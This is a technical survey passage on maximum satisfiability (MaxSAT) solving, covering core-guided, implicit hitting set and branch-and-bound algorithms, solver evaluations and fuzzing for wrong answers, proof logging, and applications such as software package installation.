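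In this example neither counter ever counted a second failure, but one does in a sample run from the PySAT documentation. Three soft clauses, each of weight 1, require different variables to be true, and hard clauses allow at most one of the three to be true. The first core contains two soft clauses, say the first two, and raises the bound to 1. If the third clause holds, both of the others must fail, so the second core consists of the third clause and the penalty for a second failure in the first core. The bound rises to 2, and the next call succeeds.

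The counters are also made of clauses. The usual design, a totalizer, splits the variables into two halves, counts each half, and combines the results with clauses such as "if at least one variable in each half is true, then at least two are true". A solver rarely needs the full count. *Incremental Cardinality Constraints for MaxSAT* (2014) describes how to extend the counters between solver calls instead of rebuilding the formula. This made several older core-guided algorithms faster and let them solve more instances.

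A solver can make hundreds of calls and still finish quickly. *Advances in Maximum Satisfiability*, a tutorial by Berg, Järvisalo and Martins (2020), shows the log of a solver working on a software upgrade problem with 94,365 hard clauses and 18,267 soft ones. The solver made 841 unsatisfiable calls and four satisfiable ones, and finished in 1.3 seconds. Only 728 of the soft clauses had appeared in a core by the end, so the solver never had to consider giving up any of the others.

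### Core minimisation and stratification

Cores that contain unnecessary clauses slow down a core-guided solver. Suppose the first core in the running example had contained all five clauses. The bound would still have risen to 1, but C4 and C5 would have lost weight to a conflict they are not part of. Even if every later core were minimal, the solver would have needed three cores instead of two.

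Large weights can make this much worse. Ansótegui and colleagues describe a formula in which a hard clause makes some variable false, a soft clause of weight m requires it to be true, and an unrelated soft clause has weight 1. The heavy soft clause is a core by itself, and using that core would raise the bound to m in one call. But if the solver includes the unrelated clause in every core, a weighted version of Fu and Malik's algorithm raises the bound by only 1 per call, so it would need a million calls for m = 1,000,000. A reasonable SAT solver would avoid this case, but more complicated formulas can cause the same problem unless every core is minimal.

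RC2, the core-guided solver by Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva, in *RC2*, is an improved version of OLL written in Python, and it won both main categories of the 2018 MaxSAT Evaluation. According to its documentation in PySAT, it has several optional ways of getting more out of each core:

- It can trim the core with repeated calls and then shrink it by deletion. RC2 abandons each deletion test after 1,000 conflicts, so the result may still be larger than a MUS, but no single test can take very long.
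- Core exhaustion checks whether two, three or more clauses of the core must fail, using only that core and the hard clauses. If three must, the bound rises by three times the core's weight.
- RC2 also looks for groups of soft clauses of which at most one can hold. It switches on one clause at a time and sees which others unit propagation makes false. A group of k clauses of equal weight must have at least k − 1 failures. For the five pigeons, this would give the bound of 4 before the first core.

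With stratification, the solver starts with only the heaviest soft clauses, handles any cores among them, and adds lighter clauses when a SAT call succeeds. The soft clauses in early cores are therefore heavy, so these cores raise the bound faster.

In the running example, the solver takes C1 first, then C2 and C4. These three clauses are satisfiable together, but only with x, y and z all true. That assignment violates C3 and C5, so the solver has a repair of total weight 3 before finding any core. It can now apply hardening, which makes a soft clause hard if its weight is at least the total weight of the best known repair. Any repair with a total weight below 3 would have to keep C1, C2 and C4, since each weighs at least 3. Keeping them forces the assignment just found, so no repair has a lower total weight.

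If nearly every clause has its own weight, adding one weight at a time leads to many successful calls that leave the lower bound unchanged. Ansótegui and colleagues therefore add several weights at once then, lowering the threshold until the clauses not yet added average more than 1.25 per distinct weight. Newer solvers still rely on the same ideas. *An Efficient Core-Guided Solver for Weighted Partial MaxSAT* (Pan, Wang and Cai, 2025) combines an extended form of stratification with core minimisation and a search for several cores that share no clauses.

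Stratification works best when the weights form a ranking, with each weight exceeding all the lower ones combined, because the solver can then settle each level completely before starting the next.

### Implicit hitting sets

OLL changes the objective after each core it finds, and each counter it adds enlarges the formula. An implicit hitting set solver keeps the original clauses and stores the cores in a separate list. It relies on the duality between conflicts and repairs, by which the cheapest repair is the cheapest hitting set of all the cores. Listing every core is usually impossible, so the solver works with the ones it has found so far.

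```
cores := empty list
repeat:
    H := cheapest hitting set of cores
    switch off the soft clauses in H and call the SAT solver
    if satisfiable: return H
    otherwise: add the new core to cores
```

The running example takes three rounds.

1. With no cores, the cheapest hitting set is empty. All five clauses stay on, and the solver returns the core {C1, C2, C3}.
2. The cheapest way to hit this core is {C3}, with weight 1. The other four clauses are inconsistent, and the solver returns {C1, C4, C5}.
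3. Two cores now need hitting. {C1} would cost 5 and {C3, C5} costs 3, which is the cheapest. The remaining clauses C1, C2 and C4 are satisfiable, so {C3, C5} is the answer.

The first repair the loop finds is always optimal. Every repair must hit every core, so it costs at least as much as the cheapest hitting set H of the cores on the list. If removing H restores consistency, H is itself a repair, and none is cheaper. Each new core contains no clause from H, while every core already on the list contains at least one, so no core can appear twice. Since there are only finitely many sets of soft clauses, the loop must end.

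Reiter's search tree also built hitting sets from conflicts as it found them, but it followed every branch. Here only the cheapest hitting set matters. Finding it is still NP-hard, and solvers usually leave it to an integer-programming solver, a program that optimises a weighted sum of whole-number variables under linear constraints. In the third round the problem is to minimise the cost formula given at the start, subject to

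$$b_1 + b_2 + b_3 \ge 1, \qquad b_1 + b_4 + b_5 \ge 1.$$

At least in the basic version, the SAT solver works without the weights, and the integer-programming solver works without the original clauses. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016) uses almost the same loop to find the lowest-weight set of hypotheses that explains an observation.

The method may need a very large number of cores. If there are 20 soft clauses of weight 1, and hard clauses force at least ten of them to fail, then any 11 of the soft clauses form a core. To rule out a set of nine as a repair, the solver needs a core that avoids all nine, and the only one consists of the other 11 clauses. It must therefore find all 167,960 cores of that size before it can conclude that nine failures are not enough. OLL needs ten cores, because with equal weights each core raises the bound by 1. However, its later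 calls also involve counters and may be harder.

MaxHS, the best-known solver of this type, addresses the problem with abstract cores, which can contain counters as well as single clauses. One such core can represent the requirement that at least ten of the 20 clauses fail. Justus and colleagues describe several other parts of the design, including seeding, which gives the integer-programming solver some constraints before the first round. For a more general optimisation problem, *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) seeds the list with all constraints that contain only variables in the cost formula. The revised MaxHS can use the commercial solver CPLEX or the open-source SCIP to compute the hitting sets.

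Strong cores matter here too. *Anytime Cooperative Implicit Hitting Set Solving* (2025) applies the approach to constraints that can fail to different degrees. It relaxes each core as far as possible while keeping it inconsistent, which in MaxSAT corresponds to removing clauses from the core. This increases the minimum weight of a hitting set, so the lower bound rises faster. Some of the relaxations tested are satisfiable, and those can lower the upper bound.

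### Branch and bound with clause learning

A branch-and-bound solver keeps the lowest cost found so far and abandons any partial assignment that cannot lead to a lower-cost solution. Older solvers did this without learning clauses. MaxCDCL combines branch and bound with the CDCL search described earlier. After each propagation, it also runs a procedure called lookahead, which estimates the minimum cost of completing the current assignment.

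Lookahead switches on the undecided soft clauses one by one and propagates after each. If this leads to a contradiction or forces another soft clause to fail, it has found a local core, which is a set of soft clauses that cannot all hold given the guesses made so far. It adds the smallest remaining weight in the core to the lower bound, subtracts that weight from each member, and starts again. Because it uses only propagation, it may miss cores that a full SAT call would find, but it is fast enough to run at almost every step.

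On the running example, suppose the first solution has all three variables false and costs 5.

1. Back at the start of the search, with nothing guessed, lookahead finds {C1, C2, C3} with weight 1 and {C1, C4, C5} with weight 2. Every solution therefore costs at least 3.
2. C1 has 2 of its weight left. Giving it up would raise the lower bound to 5, which is no improvement, so C1 must hold. The same is true of C2. This makes x and y true.
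3. The solver guesses that z is true, which gives a complete assignment of cost 3.
4. With no guesses in place, the lower bound is already 3, so nothing cheaper exists.

When the bound reaches the best known cost deeper in the search, the solver also learns a clause. Vandesande and colleagues give an example with four soft clauses of weights 3, 5, 5 and 6, where the best known cost is 7. The solver has made p and q true. Because of p, the first two soft clauses cannot both hold, which costs at least 3. Because of q, the last two cannot both hold, which costs at least 5. The total is at least 8, which exceeds 7, so the solver learns (not p or not q) and never makes both true again, whatever the values of the other variables. This clause follows from the formula together with the requirement that the solution cost less than 7, whereas an ordinary learned clause follows from the formula alone.

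The order in which lookahead tries the clauses affects how many local cores it needs. *WMaxCDCL in Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with two soft clauses of weight 10 and one of weight 1, where the best known cost is 10. The older procedure stopped at the first soft clause forced to fail, which was the light one, so it needed two cores, with weights 1 and 9, to reach 10. The new version continues propagating, finds that the other heavy clause must also fail, and gets a single core of weight 10.

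MaxCDCL also uses a technique from solution-improving search. When it finds a better solution, it may use a decision diagram to translate the new cost limit into clauses, depending on the size of the instance.

### Preprocessing and integer programming

SAT solvers simplify a formula before they start, but some of these simplifications are wrong for MaxSAT. Suppose (a) is a soft clause of weight 1 and (a or b) is a soft clause of weight 10. In SAT, the second clause is redundant because it holds whenever the first does. In MaxSAT, setting both a and b to false violates clauses with a total weight of 11, but deleting the second clause would reduce that total to 1. *Improving the Effectiveness of SAT-Based Preprocessing for MaxSAT* notes that some of the most important SAT techniques, including variable elimination, have this problem.

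*SAT-based Preprocessing for MaxSAT (extended version)* (2013) solves it by giving soft clauses labels that are kept when the preprocessor combines or simplifies the clauses. The preprocessor may delete a clause only if another clause implies it and has no labels that the deleted clause lacks. In the example, (a) and (a or b) have different labels, so both stay. The core-guided solver then relaxes labels instead of clauses. Berg and Järvisalo proved in *Impact of SAT-Based Preprocessing on Core-Guided MaxSAT Solving* that such preprocessing does not change the number of iterations a core-guided solver needs in the best case. Any best-case gain must therefore come from easier iterations.

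A program can also hand the whole MaxSAT problem to an integer-programming solver. Each clause becomes an inequality, so (not x or y) becomes (1 − x) + y ≥ 1. The solver first allows fractional values, which makes the problem much easier and gives a lower bound, though the bound may be poor. For the five pigeons, the solver can put half of each pigeon in the hole without breaking any of the pairwise bans, giving a bound of 2.5 when the true minimum is 4. It can then add stronger inequalities (here, that at most one of the five fits) or split the problem into cases.

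*Integer Linear Programming Preprocessing for Maximum Satisfiability* reports that integer-programming solvers do well on certain families of instances but are not competitive on most industrial ones. Many MaxSAT solvers therefore run an integer-programming solver for a fixed part of the available time. In the 2024 evaluation, which allowed an hour per instance, EvalMaxSAT ran the integer-programming solver SCIP for 400 seconds before starting its own core-guided search. UWrMaxSat first ran briefly to obtain bounds, passed them to SCIP, and resumed with SCIP's improved bounds if SCIP had not finished. One 2026 version of WMaxCDCL runs SCIP for the first 900 seconds.

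These time limits need a lot of tuning, and limits that work on one collection of instances may not work on another. The same study therefore tried using SCIP only to simplify the formula, without a time limit. SCIP fixes some variables and merges others that must be equal or opposite, and the program then translates the result back into clauses. If the translated formula is larger than the original, as sometimes happens, the program keeps the original. Where the formula got smaller, the number of variables fell by about a quarter on average. The method helped five of the six solvers tested.

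### Which approach suits which instance

Core-guided search works well when a formula has many soft clauses, few of them must fail, and the cores are small, as in the software upgrade with 18,267 soft clauses. Liffiton and Sakallah report an extreme case from the 2008 evaluation in *Generalizing Core-Guided Max-SAT*: one core-guided solver finished 72 of 112 industrial instances, and no other approach finished more than ten. But core-guided solvers were among the worst on random and purpose-built instances. The older branch-and-bound solvers did well on those, probably because the formulas were small and their conflicts involved a large part of the clauses. Clause learning was meant to make branch and bound useful on industrial formulas too.

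If a large share of the soft clauses must fail, raising the lower bound core by core takes many steps. Solution-improving search may then be faster because it starts with a solution and lowers the upper bound. Its limit on the total weight of failed clauses is easiest to express when the weights are equal or take only a few values.

Instances with many different weights are also harder for core-guided solvers, because each core can leave behind clauses with small remaining weights that take part in later cores. In a comparison on 100 instances, *Introducing Clause Cuts* (2025) found that RC2 seemed to slow down as the weights grew, while the integer-programming methods did not. An implicit hitting set solver handles the weights with integer programming, so it should have an advantage on such instances. The results of Justus and colleagues are consistent with this, since the revised MaxHS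 was competitive on weighted instances and comparatively poor on unweighted ones. It also solved instances that each of the other leading solvers missed.

These tendencies don't reliably predict which solver will perform best on a new problem. Ihalainen and colleagues write that the reasons for the differences between problem domains are not well understood. They also show that a single general algorithm, built on abstract cores, can reproduce solution-improving, core-guided and implicit hitting set search, so the approaches are more closely related than they seem from their descriptions.

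Someone with a new kind of problem should therefore try several solvers, or one that combines approaches. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) describes such a combination for problems with several cost formulas. OLL first raises the lower bound for each formula separately, then a second algorithm starts from the rewritten formulas and reuses the counters.

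### Anytime solving

When no exact method finishes in time, a user may still want the best repair found so far. An anytime solver returns successively better repairs as it runs, and the user can stop it at any point. Solution-improving search already works this way. Basic core-guided search finds no repair until it finishes, because it stops at its first satisfiable call, but stratification lets it find complete solutions along the way.

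The first solution can be very poor. In the log from the tutorial by Berg and colleagues, it cost about 37 times as much as the optimum. A lower bound helps users judge whether to continue the search. If the best repair found so far costs 105 and the solver has proved that every repair costs at least 100, any further saving will be less than 5%.

Other solvers don't try to prove that their answer is optimal, and many of these use stochastic local search. They start from some assignment and change one variable at a time, usually choosing a change that lowers the cost. On the running example, this gets stuck if it starts with all three variables false, because that assignment costs 5 and changing x, y or z alone raises the cost to 6, 6 or 7. To escape, the solver can temporarily increase the weight of clauses that keep failing. If it treats C1 as having weight 7 instead of 5, making x true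 lowers the cost from 7 to 6. Making y true and then z true lowers it to 4 and then 3. This is the optimal repair, but the search can't prove that it is.

Another way to save time is to solve a simplified problem. *Approximation Strategies for Incomplete MaxSAT* (2018) tests two ways to do this. One replaces groups of similar weights with a single weight, which makes the cost limit easier to express. The other divides the minimisation into smaller problems that the solver handles in turn. With the right settings, these strategies outperformed the best incomplete solvers of the time, but they may miss the optimum even with unlimited time. For instance, handling heavy clauses first and keeping that result fixed while handling lighter ones leads to the same mistake as the greedy search that kept the program and lifted 100 bans.

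How good an anytime solver looks depends on when it is stopped. *Better Understandings and Configurations in MaxSAT Local Search Solvers* (2024) measured solution quality throughout the run and found behaviour that comparisons at a single time limit had missed. A solver that is ahead after one minute may be behind after five, so a user who needs an answer within a minute should compare solvers at one minute.

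A repair from an anytime solver may not even be minimal. An MCS extractor that starts from the solver's assignment can make the repair minimal without increasing its total weight.

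## How many instances do MaxSAT solvers finish, and can their answers be trusted?

The best exact MaxSAT solvers finish about three quarters of the instances in recent test collections within an hour each. Most of these instances come from the MaxSAT Evaluation, a public comparison of solvers that researchers have held almost every year since 2006.

### The MaxSAT Evaluation

Anyone can submit a solver or a set of instances, and the instances usually come as a family from one application. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2018* (Bacchus, Järvisalo and Martins, 2019) lists that year's new families, which include families for seating students near people they like, giving a database user the right permissions, and shortening the rules a program uses to classify data. One of the new families in 2023 came from research on measuring how inconsistent a set of statements is.

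The organisers draw instances at random from new and old families and cap the number from each family, because a few applications had dominated the test sets before 2017. In 2018 the cap was 40 instances per new family and 25 per old one. The 1,200 instances in the exact tracks that year ranged from 111 clauses to 51 million. They included purpose-built formulas but no purely random ones. The organisers stopped separating purpose-built instances from industrial ones in 2017 because they found the distinction vague, so the results cover both kinds.

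The MaxSAT Evaluation has two exact tracks, one for weighted and one for unweighted instances. Solvers get an hour and 32 GB of memory per instance, and an instance counts only if the solver finds an optimal repair and reports it as optimal. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2023* (Martins, Berg and colleagues, 2023) reports that EvalMaxSAT finished 433 of the 572 unweighted instances (76%) and a version of MaxCDCL finished 446 of the 558 weighted ones (80%). The top three solvers were within five instances of each other in the unweighted track and within 14 in the weighted track, and the improvement over 2022 was small. The winning version of MaxCDCL also ran the integer-programming solver SCIP and the hitting set solver MaxHS for fixed periods, so its score does not measure branch and bound alone.

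The anytime tracks use harder instances and shorter limits. In 2023 the organisers took 339 instances, 30% of the exact set, that no exact solver had finished within 60 seconds. If those were all the instances that qualified, some solver finished about 70% of the exact set within a minute, while the best single solver finished 76% to 80% within an hour. Most instances would then be either solved within a minute or too hard to finish in an hour.

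An anytime solver's score on an instance is roughly the lowest known cost divided by the cost of the solution it found, or zero if it found none. The 2023 winner, NuWLS-c, averaged 0.79 on weighted instances after 60 seconds and 0.90 after 300. If its score had been the same on every instance, the cost of its repairs would have been about 27% above the best known after 60 seconds and 11% above after 300. NuWLS-c combines local search with a SAT-based solver. The one entrant that used local search without a SAT solver scored only 0.30 after 60 seconds and 0.31 after 300.

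*The MaxSAT Evaluation 2026* (Berg, 2026) reports that the organisers of that year's evaluation, the 20th, added a third anytime limit of between 900 and 1,800 seconds and kept the exact value secret. This makes it harder to tune a solver to a particular stopping time. Technion's *Outstanding Global Achievement for Student Yam Slonimsky at MaxSAT 2026* reports that Aperture, a solver by its master's student Yam Slonimsky, won four of the six anytime categories and came second and third in the other two. Nadel, Slonimski and Strichman had already found that Aperture outscored the 2024 winner in all four of that year's anytime categories.

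### The Freiburg comparison

In July 2026, Justus and colleagues at the University of Freiburg published a comparison of solvers on a larger set. They pooled the exact-track instances from 2022, 2023 and 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 3,101. Each solver had an hour and 28 GB of memory per instance. The researchers mainly wanted to test their revision of MaxHS. The original solver's developers had not updated it since 2022, and it could no longer enter the evaluation because it depended on the commercial solver CPLEX.

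| Solver | All (3,101) | Unweighted (1,557) | Weighted (1,544) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASHWMaxSAT | 2,333 | 1,145 | 1,188 |
| UWrMaxSAT | 2,315 | 1,178 | 1,137 |
| MaxHS, 2022 version | 2,286 | 1,140 | 1,146 |
| EvalMaxSAT | 2,285 | 1,159 | 1,126 |
| MaxHS, revised, with CPLEX | 2,252 | 1,107 | 1,145 |
| MaxHS, revised, with SCIP | 2,225 | 1,093 | 1,132 |
| WMaxCDCL | 2,200 | 1,118 | 1,082 |
| MaxHS, revised, exact arithmetic | 2,118 | 1,051 | 1,067 |

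CASHWMaxSAT, the overall winner, finished 75% of the instances and WMaxCDCL finished 71%, but the solvers did not all finish the same instances. The revised MaxHS with CPLEX solved 89 instances that CASHWMaxSAT did not, so the two together solved 2,422. It solved 246 that WMaxCDCL did not, and those two together solved 2,446. Someone who already has MaxHS and can run one more solver for an hour would therefore gain more from WMaxCDCL than from CASHWMaxSAT.

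Changing a single setting can change which instances a solver finishes without changing the total. When Justus and colleagues switched off preprocessing in the revised MaxHS, it finished 59 instances it had not finished before, but no longer finished 59 others.

### What a solved count leaves out

A solver's score of 75% is not its chance of solving a new problem, because the instances are not a random sample of the problems people have. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, summarises a panel on test instances from an October 2025 meeting of organisers from 15 automated reasoning competitions. The panelists said that test sets often come from areas where current tools already do well, or from a small group of contributors, and may not reflect real tasks. They also warned that reusing the same instances encourages developers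 to fit their solvers to them.

This bias probably raises the scores, because people whose formulas no solver can finish may give up on MaxSAT and never submit them. At the same meeting, Daniel Le Berre started an initiative called "my solver times out" to make submitting instances easier. Organisers can lower the scores by choosing harder instances. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which covers a closely related problem with weighted sums in place of clauses, limited the number of easy instances (Roussel 2026, *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2026*).

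Rankings depend on the mix of instances too. WMaxCDCL won the unweighted exact track in 2024, but in the Freiburg comparison it finished fewer unweighted instances than four other solvers. The hardware also differed, which may matter because WMaxCDCL switches methods after a fixed 1,200 seconds. *SAT, MaxSAT, and SMT* (2026) compared solvers on a new kind of problem, computing how many errors a quantum error-correcting code can withstand, and found that branch and bound clearly outperformed core-based solvers on the hard instances.

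A solved count also doesn't show how running time grows with instance size. If a solver finishes 75 of the 100 instances in a family, its running time might grow in proportion to the number of clauses, or it might double with every ten clauses added. Either could produce that score, depending on the sizes the contributor chose. Measuring growth requires a series of similar instances of increasing size. *Pseudo-Boolean Competition 2025* (Roussel, 2025) describes an experimental track that uses such series.

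A formula's size alone is a poor guide to its difficulty. In one family from the 2018 evaluation, the goal is to make as many variables true as possible when at most k may be true. Making any k variables true is an optimal solution, and the formulas have fewer than 5,000 clauses. Yet Bacchus and colleagues point out that implicit hitting set solvers must take exponential time on them, for the same reason as in the earlier example where at least ten of 20 soft clauses had to fail.

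### Wrong answers

A short program can check part of a MaxSAT answer by going through the formula once, confirming that the assignment satisfies every hard clause, and adding up the weights of the soft clauses that fail. This shows that the repair works and gives its total weight, but it doesn't show that no other repair has a lower weight. If the solver is wrong only about whether its repair has the lowest weight, the user still has a consistent set of constraints but has given up more than necessary.

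In 2018 the organisers treated a claim of optimality as wrong if a better solution was known. This check misses errors on instances that only one solver finishes. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition has the same problem. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page for the competition's soft-constraint track, warns that some wrong answers may go unnoticed.

Paxian and Biere (2026), in *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, looked for solver errors by fuzzing. Their program generates millions of small but difficult formulas, runs several solvers on each, and compares the answers. When a solver fails, a second program shrinks the formula by deleting parts as long as the failure persists, much as the deletion method shrinks a core to a MUS. In 100 hours they found previously unknown failures in almost all of 43 solvers from recent evaluations. They counted crashes and extreme slowness as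 failures too, so this does not mean that almost all the solvers gave wrong answers.

They turned the shrunken formulas into a test suite, and the 2024 evaluation required every solver to go through it. The average failure rate of the exact weighted solvers then fell by more than half. The suite probably accounts for much of the drop, but the comparison is between different years, and four teams also reported using the fuzzer itself during development.

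Justus and colleagues tested MaxHS with the same fuzzer in about 1.5 million runs. In the table, a wrong model means that either the reported cost or the assignment was optimal, but not both. Wrong results are more serious errors, such as reporting a solution as optimal when one with a lower cost exists.

| Version of MaxHS | Total weight | Crashes | Wrong results | Wrong models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
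| 2022 version | up to $2^{32}$ | 38,049 | 31,458 | 19,341 |
| Revised, with CPLEX | up to $2^{32}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revised, with SCIP | up to $2^{32}$ | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Revised, exact arithmetic | up to $2^{32}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 version | above $2^{32}$ | 140,632 | 21,942 | 32,725 |
| Revised, with CPLEX | above $2^{32}$ | 10,992 | 20,936 | 0 |
| Revised, with SCIP | above $2^{32}$ | 15,164 | 39,768 | 0 |
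| Revised, exact arithmetic | above $2^{32}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revision removed nearly all errors on formulas with small weights. One of the bugs appeared when a clause contained the same literal twice. Years of competition had never exposed it because no evaluation instance has such a clause. A user's formulas might well have one. Another bug made the solver delete clauses that were not redundant, so its solution could violate them.

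With large weights, the revised version crashes far less often than the old one. It gives about as many wrong results with CPLEX and more with SCIP, but this comparison somewhat favors the old version, which crashed on many of these formulas before it could give any answer.

The remaining errors come from rounding inside CPLEX and SCIP. Both store numbers in a standard format that represents every whole number exactly only up to $2^{53}$, about nine quadrillion. $2^{53}+1$ is rounded to $2^{53}$, so two repairs whose total weights differ by 1 can look equally good. The MaxSAT file format allows weights up to $2^{63}-1$, and large weights arise easily when someone encodes a strict ranking by doubling the weight at each step (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). With 54 clauses, the total already exceeds $2^{53}$.

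The exact mode avoids rounding and made no errors in the fuzzing. But it solved 107 fewer instances (about 5%) than the ordinary version with SCIP and used almost twice as much memory.

Fuzzing results are a poor guide to how often a solver errs in normal use, since Paxian and Biere designed the formulas to cause trouble. On the 3,101 evaluation instances, Justus and colleagues checked whether every reported cost matched the solution and whether any other solver had found a lower one. They found one wrong result, from the revised MaxHS with SCIP, on an instance with large weights. The old MaxHS's higher score therefore did not come from wrong answers that this check could detect. The researchers suspect that the revision is slower partly because they removed unsound shortcuts and partly because it needs retuning.

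### Certified answers

One can require each solver to prove its answer instead of comparing solvers. With proof logging, the solver records its reasoning as it runs, and a separate, much simpler program checks every step. The user then needs to trust only the checker. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the main track must provide a certificate for every answer, whether the formula is satisfiable or not.

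A MaxSAT proof must show that no solution costs less than the one found. In the running example, b1 to b5 are 1 if the corresponding clause fails and 0 otherwise. The clauses C1, C2 and C3 then become

$$x + b_1 \ge 1, \qquad (1-x) + y + b_2 \ge 1, \qquad (1-y) + b_3 \ge 1.$$

Adding all three cancels x and y and leaves b1 + b2 + b3 ≥ 1, which means that at least one of the three clauses fails. The same steps for C1, C4 and C5 give b1 + b4 + b5 ≥ 1. Adding the first result to twice the second gives

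$$3b_1 + b_2 + b_3 + 2b_4 + 2b_5 \ge 3.$$

The actual cost is 5b1 + 3b2 + b3 + 3b4 + 2b5. Each coefficient is at least as large as the corresponding one in this inequality, so every solution costs at least 3. The assignment with all three variables true costs 3, so 3 is the minimum cost. The checker only has to do the additions and needs no information about how the solver found them.

Proof logging now exists for all four exact approaches. According to Paxian and Biere, it first appeared in unweighted solvers in 2022, then in weighted core-guided search in 2023 and solution-improving search in 2024. Vandesande and colleagues added it to the branch-and-bound solver MaxCDCL. For implicit hitting sets, the integer-programming solver must also prove that its last hitting set is optimal. The preprocessor in the revised MaxHS can also produce proofs, but MaxHS does not yet check them.

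For MaxCDCL, writing the proof added little to the running time, but checking it remained difficult. In the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, solvers had one hour per instance, while the checker had five hours and each proof could take up to 100 GB (CRIL, 2026). Roussel reports that the solvers produced more than 5 TB of proofs in total.

A solver's answer can still be wrong when a checker has accepted its proof. Paxian and Biere found a formula on which CGSS, a core-guided solver with proof logging, reported an optimal solution and the checker accepted its proof, but another solver then found a better solution. Either the checker accepted an invalid step, or the proof showed something other than that the reported solution was optimal. They found the error only because they had kept comparing solvers even when a proof was available.

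## Where does industry restore consistency this way?

Package managers are the most widely used application of these methods. They have only a few seconds to find a solution, whereas solver evaluations usually allow an hour per instance. Engineers also apply the methods to car orders that can't be built, faulty circuits and programs, medical ontologies, and infeasible planning models. The encodings differ mainly in which constraints are soft.

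| Application | Variables | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | A repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software installation | whether each version of a package is installed | dependencies, conflicts, the new request | each installed package stays | packages to remove |
| Vehicle configuration | whether the car has each option | the manufacturer's rules | the customer's choices | choices to change |
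| Fault localisation | signals or program values, and whether each part works | the design and the failing tests | each gate or statement works | parts to correct |
| Medical ontologies | whether each statement is kept and what follows from it | the rules of inference, and a ban on one wrong conclusion | each statement is kept | statements to withdraw |
| Linear and integer programs | quantities, some of them whole numbers | whatever the modeller protects | the other limits and requirements | limits to drop |

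The last application uses inequalities instead of clauses, but the definitions of conflict and repair are the same.

### Installing software

The running example is a tiny installation problem. Real ones have a variable for every version of every package. A dependency can also offer a choice. If package a needs either c or d, the clause is (not a or c or d). Usually, at most one version of a package can be installed. According to *Package Managers à la Carte* (2026), the number of clauses needed for this rule grows with the square of the number of versions, or only linearly if the solver handles "at most one" directly.

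The best measurements of repair on real users' machines come from *OPIUM* (Tucker, Shuffelton and colleagues, 2007), which replayed 52,668 installation attempts by 600 users of a Debian-based Linux system. It compared Debian's installer, apt-get, with a new tool, also called OPIUM, that uses an optimising solver. apt-get limits its backtracking to save time, so it can miss solutions. It failed on 357 attempts, and OPIUM found a solution for 322 of them. Those 322 were 0.6% of all attempts, but 23% of the users had at least one such failure. In the worst case, apt-get removed 61 packages, including the Linux kernel, to install the programming language OCaml, while OPIUM removed about 20 and kept the kernel.

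apt-get took 3.1 seconds on average. OPIUM took about 3.5 times as long when nothing had to be removed, and six times as long otherwise, so roughly 11 and 19 seconds. Very little of this was solving time. Most of it went on reading the package list, discarding packages irrelevant to the request, and finding out which installed packages were in the way. Without the discarding step, OPIUM would have needed minutes.

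OPIUM decides what to remove by finding a core among the installed packages, setting the whole core aside, and repeating this until the new package fits. An optimiser then puts back as many of the set-aside packages as possible. The result is not always the minimum removal, although Tucker and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose the new package needs one of four libraries. The first conflicts with the installed packages A, B and C, the second with A and X, the third with B and X, and the fourth with C and X. Removing A and X is enough. But if the first core is {A, B, C}, the procedure sets those three aside and never considers removing X, so it removes three packages instead of two. An implicit hitting set solver would avoid this by continuing to look for cores that involve X.

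Eclipse, a platform for programming tools, has used a solver of this kind since 2008 to install its extensions. Le Berre and Rapicault, in *Dependency Management for the Eclipse Ecosystem*, report two years of use on millions of computers, with repositories of more than 10,000 components and solutions of about 3,000. Finding a solution was easy and took little backtracking, but it was hard to design weights that produced the solution users expected. The installer penalises old versions, rewards optional components, and tries not to change software unrelated to the request.

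These weights can produce ties. Suppose component A has three versions with penalties of 2, 4 and 8, from newest to oldest, and B has two with penalties of 2 and 4. If the newest versions are incompatible, the solver can choose the second-newest A with the newest B, or the newest A with the older B, and both pairs have a total penalty of 6. A strict ranking of the components would break the tie, but Le Berre and Rapicault decided against one because the components come from many organisations and there was no obvious way to say whose mattered more.

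Eclipse never removes a component that the user explicitly installed. If it can't meet a request without removing one, it uses QuickXplain to compute a MUS and shows the user the chain of dependencies behind the conflict. Computing this explanation could take up to a minute in the largest development repositories. Running QuickXplain only on a core that the solver had already found cut some of these times from tens of seconds to a few seconds.

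Linux upgrade problems, with up to 50,000 packages, were harder. Some remained difficult for Le Berre and Rapicault even after they switched to a faster core-guided solver. A related tool for these problems stops by default after 200 search conflicts when it uses Eclipse's cost formula, according to its documentation on the Eclipse wiki.

### Package managers without a standard SAT solver

Many package managers do not call a SAT solver. Wayne, in *NP-Complete isn't (always) Hard*, expected to find SAT solvers throughout this field but found mostly ad hoc programs and an algorithm called PubGrub. He guesses that this is because translating the problem into clauses is difficult, adds overhead, discards useful structure, and makes it harder to tell users which requirements conflict. Eclipse avoids the last problem by keeping one constraint per dependency, so that it can translate a MUS back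 into dependencies. Like SAT solvers that learn clauses, PubGrub records the reason for each dead end and reuses it, but it doesn't search for a minimum-weight repair.

Debian's new solver uses a simple backtracking search that propagates forced choices but does not learn clauses (Klode, 2024, *The new APT 3.0 solver*). Three months later, Klode reported that it failed to terminate on his own upgrade from one Ubuntu release to the next (2024, *APT 3.0 solver updates*). By 2025 he had tested many such upgrades and could no longer trigger the problem, although clause learning was still unfinished. Ubuntu still set a ten-second limit, because an unsolvable request with 300 upgrades could in principle require trying $2^{300}$ combinations (*Evaluating the new APT solver in 25.04*). The usual delay was under a second, and the solver became the default in the following release.

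Klode suggests that the simple search is usually enough because the packages the user chose to install must stay, and their dependencies force so much else that few decisions remain. But the requirement to keep the chosen packages is a hard constraint in apt and a soft one in apt-get. According to Ubuntu's *Announcement* of the new default, apt will not remove manually installed packages, while apt-get may.

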